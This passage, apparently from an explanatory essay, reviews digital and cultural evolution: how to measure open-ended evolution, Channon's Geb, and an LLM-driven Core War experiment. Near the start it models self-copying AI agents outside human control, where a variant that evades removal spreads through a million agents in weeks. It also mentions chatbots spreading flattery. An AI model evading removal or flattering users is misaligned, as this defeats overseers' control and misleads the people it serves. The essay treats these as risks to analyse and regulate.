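People also adapt through culture, which changes faster than genes for some of the same reasons. They can improve a technique deliberately and teach it to anyone, not only to their children. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Rates look faster when measured over shorter periods, so he compared them over equal ones. Over a thousand years, a typical dimension of an object changed by about 42%, and a typical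 dimension of an animal by about 6%. Over one year the difference was small, at about 2.2% and 1.5%.

Culture can also stay the same for a long time. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, and that conformity and punishment for breaking norms slow cultural change. His data come from traditional crafts, so they don't show how quickly people today can learn to recognise a manipulative chatbot. But social learning does not necessarily keep pace with software that a company can replace overnight.

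Legislators might have time to respond to gradual selection among AI models in the market, but not to a developer that gave all its models a new trait in one update. Suppose that a law takes three years to pass, and that developers release new models every three months. In those 12 generations, a trait with a 1% advantage would grow from 1% of models to only 1.1%. To go from 1% to 99%, models with the trait would have to leave more than twice as many copies as the others in every generation. A developer that made an update like that to all its models could also reverse it quickly, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o.

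Self-copying agents outside human control would leave much less time. Suppose each generation takes three days, and a variant that can evade removal leaves ten times as many successors as the others. With an advantage this large, *s* in the formula becomes ln(10), or 2.3, and the variant spreads through a million agents in 12 generations, or 36 days. With only a 1% advantage, it would need about 23 years. So the strength of selection matters far more here than whether a generation takes two days or three.

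Müller and colleagues want governments to regulate before such agents appear. They argue that nobody can predict the timing with much confidence, because AI companies disclose too little and progress in AI may speed up further progress. If a law passed in advance controlled who may copy AI systems and where, it would apply to every variant, so it would not have to keep pace with evolution. A law against one harmful behaviour would go out of date more easily, because a new variant could do similar harm in a way the law did not cover.

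## Whether digital evolution keeps producing novelty

A population of programs can go through thousands of generations a day and still stop producing anything new. Most of the digital populations that researchers have tested for lasting novelty seem to have stopped. If this is a general rule, forecasts that depend on selection finding new designs for a very long time, such as Bostrom's forecast of minds that split into modules, become less likely. But it would not prevent harms that need little novelty, such as flattery, which can spread among chatbots within a few rounds of selection because models can already flatter.

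Lasting novelty would also make evolving systems harder to control. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out that a researcher chooses only the starting conditions of such a system and may be unable to predict what it produces. Restrictions that keep the products safe may also stop the system from inventing anything useful.

### Rival definitions

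Researchers at a workshop in York came close to agreeing that open-ended evolution requires continuing novelty, according to Alastair Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). Some researchers also require the most complex organisms to keep becoming more complex. Bacteria could meet the first requirement but not the second by adapting to new drugs indefinitely without becoming more complex.

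Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's expected error about item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

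- Novelty: for any *t* and any later item *T*, there is an even later item *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: seeing more items always helps, so ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

Suppose an engineering student who has seen ten aircraft designs predicts the 20th with an error of 5 and the 40th with an error of 8. The later design is harder to predict, so the series meets the condition for novelty. It is also learnable if the student's error on the 20th design falls to 2 after seeing the first 19. Random static on a television isn't novel in this sense, because once viewers have learned its statistics, later static is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help viewers predict the next one.

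By this definition, a system can be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing a human observer new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. They also count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. People had set AlphaGo's goal, so on this view lasting novelty doesn't require emergent fitness.

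The definition is less helpful for predicting how a population will evolve. If the population's products became too complicated for people to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended for them, but it might still be producing new adaptations, including dangerous ones. Tests based on adaptation avoid this problem.

### Counting what persists

The best-known test of this kind comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. It assumes that a useful innovation will tend to last. The calculation has five steps:

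1. Choose which components to track, such as genes, whole genomes or families of species.
2. Give each component a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists.
3. Count the components present, which gives the diversity. Add up their counters to get the total activity, and divide by the diversity to get the mean activity.
4. Add up the counters of components that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, and divide by the diversity. This is the new activity.
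5. Repeat the measurements in a "neutral shadow" and subtract the results.

The shadow is a second simulation with the same mutation rate and timing of births and deaths as the real one, but it chooses at random which organisms reproduce and die. Components such as genomes can last there only by luck. Suppose three genomes in the real simulation have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps, so their mean activity is 50. If mean activity in the shadow is 48, luck could explain nearly all of their persistence, but if it is 5, most of their persistence probably reflects adaptation.

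The results place a system in one of three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Nothing lasts longer than chance would allow |
| 2 | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Useful innovations appear but do not accumulate |
| 3 | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Useful innovations accumulate |

A quantity is "unbounded" here only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so one that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded.

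Bedau, Snyder and colleagues' *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997) compared the fossil record with two simulations: Evita, a simplified relative of Tierra without parasites, and Bugs, in which agents search for food. In both simulations, the important improvements came early, and the population then drifted among genomes that worked equally well. Neither simulation showed a long-term trend, whereas in the fossil record since the Cambrian explosion, both diversity and total activity rose faster than linearly.

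The 1998 study put the fossil record in class 3. It also tested Echo, a more elaborate simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate. Echo fell into class 1 or 2, depending on settings such as the mutation rate.

Bedau and colleagues expected Tierra to do no better, despite its parasites. Russell Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that when Bedau later applied the statistics to Tierra, it did not reach the top class. Standish also measured the complexity of Tierra's creatures directly, in a run that did not favour small size. The creatures got longer, but he found no increase in complexity. The growth to hundreds of instructions that Ray saw in his size-neutral runs is therefore not good evidence of growing complexity.

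The comparison with nature is less secure than the simulation results. Bedau and colleagues used no shadow for the fossils, reasoning that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving fossils. More fossils survive from recent periods, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. The fossil curve also looks like the early part of a Bugs run, before activity levelled off, so evolution on Earth may not have reached its limits yet.

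### Geb and stricter tests

The strongest claim that digital evolution keeps producing novelty concerns Geb, a simulated world that Channon built. The original version held up to 400 agents, each controlled by a neural network that grew according to the agent's genes. A gene could replace one neuron with two others and specify their connections. The networks responded to signals from other agents' networks and determined when agents turned, reproduced or tried to kill one another. Channon set no fitness score, so an agent's success depended mostly on how the others behaved.

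In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to reach class 3. The run he described in detail included more than 580 million births. The diversity of active genes stayed bounded, but their mean activity kept rising far above the shadow's, and this pattern also counts as unbounded evolution. Three of the 20 runs went wrong. In two, the population nearly died out, and in the third it was taken over by agents that never reproduced or moved forward but kept turning and trying to kill.

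Channon then looked for flaws in the test Geb had passed. One flaw was that a single gene that never disappears can make mean activity grow for ever. If there are 50 genes, that gene alone raises the mean by 1/50 in every time step, even if all the others come and go. The median would avoid this problem, but when he compared Geb's median activity with the shadow's, the difference seemed bounded. He didn't trust that result either, because the shadow had drifted so far from the real population that it was no longer a fair comparison.

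He solved this by resetting the shadow at regular intervals to match the real population and comparing only the changes between resets. Geb passed this stricter version of the test, which also used the median. Other researchers tried to fool the test with systems that were clearly not lifelike, including populations that changed only by chance and ones with fixed fitness scores, but none of these systems passed.

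Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) combines these methods into five steps. The first checks whether total activity keeps growing, and the second and third use the resetting shadow to check whether the growth reflects adaptation. The fourth checks whether complexity can keep rising if researchers enlarge the system, and the fifth measures how quickly it rises. According to Channon, Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the third step.

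In a newer attempt, *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) simulated agents that ate one another and inherited traits such as speed and lifespan. Total activity seemed unbounded in eight of 20 runs, bounded in four and unclear in the rest. Once they subtracted the shadow's activity, no run passed, and new activity was mostly zero. They judged the graphs by eye and treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. They suggest that the simulation might do better if they tracked individuals or species instead.

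These counters also increase when components merely survive, so *Flow-Lenia* (2025) adds a measure that increases only when a component's share of the population is growing.

Geb's complexity grew, but very slowly. Channon measured it as the largest number of different genes that any agent used to build its neural network. If he raised only the limit on population or only the limit on neurons, complexity levelled off. When he raised both, it increased according to roughly

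complexity ≈ 10.2 + 1.87 log₂(*L* / 10)

where *L* is the length of the square world's side and each agent can have up to 2*L* neurons. Doubling both limits therefore adds fewer than two genes. At the largest size he tested, with room for 6,400 agents, the formula gives about 16 genes. With room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, it would give only about 53.

Channon's comparison with the 20,000 or so protein-coding genes of a tiny worm is only rough, because a gene in Geb is not equivalent to a gene in an animal. The slow growth is still a serious practical limit. Channon observed agents following, fighting, fleeing from and mimicking one another, but their behaviour soon became too difficult to interpret, so it is hard to tell what Geb's later adaptations do. The test is therefore better evidence that useful genes kept appearing than that interesting new behaviours did.

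### Why digital populations stagnate

One likely reason these systems stop producing novelty is that their environments offer too few ways to succeed. In Evita, a program could do better only by copying itself faster, so little was left to discover once it copied itself efficiently. A fixed fitness score has a similar effect. *Creativity in Evolution* explains that the population moves towards a peak that somebody has defined in advance. In Avida, parasites drove their hosts towards harder logic functions, but only nine functions were available.

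Bedau and colleagues thought that life on Earth escapes this limit because organisms create opportunities for others. For example, trees give birds places to nest, and the birds provide food for parasites. Tierra's parasites and cheaters also lived off opportunities that other creatures created, but this apparently did not lead to an endless series of new ways to live.

The way a system represents its organisms may also restrict them. Hughes and colleagues cite a proposal by Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley that the representation must not limit how complex an organism can become. De Pinho and Sinapayen's agents probably fail this condition, because mutation can change their speed or lifespan but cannot give them a new kind of organ or action. A fixed instruction set is less restrictive, but the experiments with BFF and SUBLEQ showed that the choice of language affects which programs evolution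 can reach in practice.

Small populations and limited computing power are another possible cause. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites the work on Geb as evidence that computing resources at least partly constrain artificial life. Bedau and colleagues, however, were confident that more space and time would not change the pattern in Evita or Bugs. Both views could be right, because there was little left to discover in Evita, whereas a larger Geb could support more complex agents. Even in Geb, the gains were so small that faster computers alone are unlikely to be enough.

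Finally, digital organisms may lack a way to combine into larger ones, whereas single cells combined to form the first animals. Biologists call such a change a major transition. Channon suggests that complexity might grow faster in simulations if such transitions kept happening, or if populations kept getting better at evolving.

Researchers using activity statistics could miss a transition, because they must choose which components to count in advance. If they track cells, they won't count the first animal as a new component. Bedau and colleagues replied that they would still expect a burst of new cell types, and that Echo showed nothing similar.

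These explanations are hard to separate because researchers have rarely changed one feature of a system at a time. Geb's results are the clearest, since Channon varied its two limits separately and together.

### A language model in Core War

Language models might help with one of these problems, because they can make large changes to a program without breaking it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The title refers to the biological hypothesis that organisms must constantly evolve just to keep up with their competitors.

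In Core War, programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 instructions and take turns running. Any warrior can overwrite another's code, including with an instruction that stops any process that runs it. The last warrior still running wins. Some warriors scatter this instruction through memory, some search for opponents before attacking, and others copy themselves to be harder to eliminate.

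Each run started with one warrior, a program written by a person. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then wrote and modified programs to defeat it. The best one joined the list of opponents, and in the next round the model had to produce a warrior that could fight both. The list kept growing, but old warriors never changed. During each round, the system also kept the best program of each of many types, which differed in how much memory they used and how many processes they started. Later warriors were less successful without this variety.

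The researchers designed the fitness score to reward warriors for lasting longer and for eliminating others. If *N* warriors fight for up to *T* time steps, the survivors at each step share *N*/*T* points equally. In a fight between two warriors, one that dies halfway through gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. A warrior's score depends on its opponents, as it would in Tierra, but copying itself in memory gives it no descendants in the next round. The system's rules determine which programs the language model modifies, so this is a breeder scenario with a changing test.

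Warriors bred against a growing set of opponents kept getting better at fighting opponents they had never met. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 warriors written by people, and the share they beat or tied with rose over successive rounds. One of the best beat or tied with about 85%. Warriors bred against a single opponent each beat or tied with only about 28% on average. A growing set of opponents therefore seems to encourage general skill.

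Making warriors fight earlier champions as well as the latest one also led to 77% fewer cycles in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. In such a cycle, a population can keep changing without making lasting progress.

However, the warriors' behaviour, measured by their results against human opponents, gradually converged across 96 runs with different starting warriors. It also changed less from one round to the next within each run. Some of this slowdown follows from the design. The newest warrior is half of the opposition in the second round but only a tenth in the tenth, so the test changes less each round. That does not explain why separate runs became more similar. The effect was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs.

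The source code in Digital Red Queen did not converge, but this does not necessarily show lasting novelty, because different programs can behave in the same way. Evita's genomes also kept changing after its programs had stopped improving. Digital Red Queen therefore shows continued improvement towards what may be a single general strategy, which is closer to solving a hard problem than to open-ended evolution.

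The experiment cannot show what language models could do in a richer environment. Warriors were limited to 100 instructions, and GPT-4.1 mini was a small model even by 2025 standards. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests, which suggests that the game or the method limited the results more than model size did. The model that wrote the changes also stayed the same throughout, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

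Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed set of data cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned the patterns in that data. They thought a model might be endlessly novel if it could run experiments and learn from the results, which would give it information beyond its original training data.

Most AI development already has such sources, because developers keep adding data, tasks and hardware, and people keep finding new uses for the models. Channon distinguishes self-contained simulations from systems that include continuing human activity, such as the economy and the evolution of technology. Bedau and colleagues suspected that the global economy might belong in class 3. The stagnation of self-contained simulations is therefore weak evidence that AI models will stop changing. It is more relevant to a population of programs cut off from new data and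 human designers, with only one another to adapt to.
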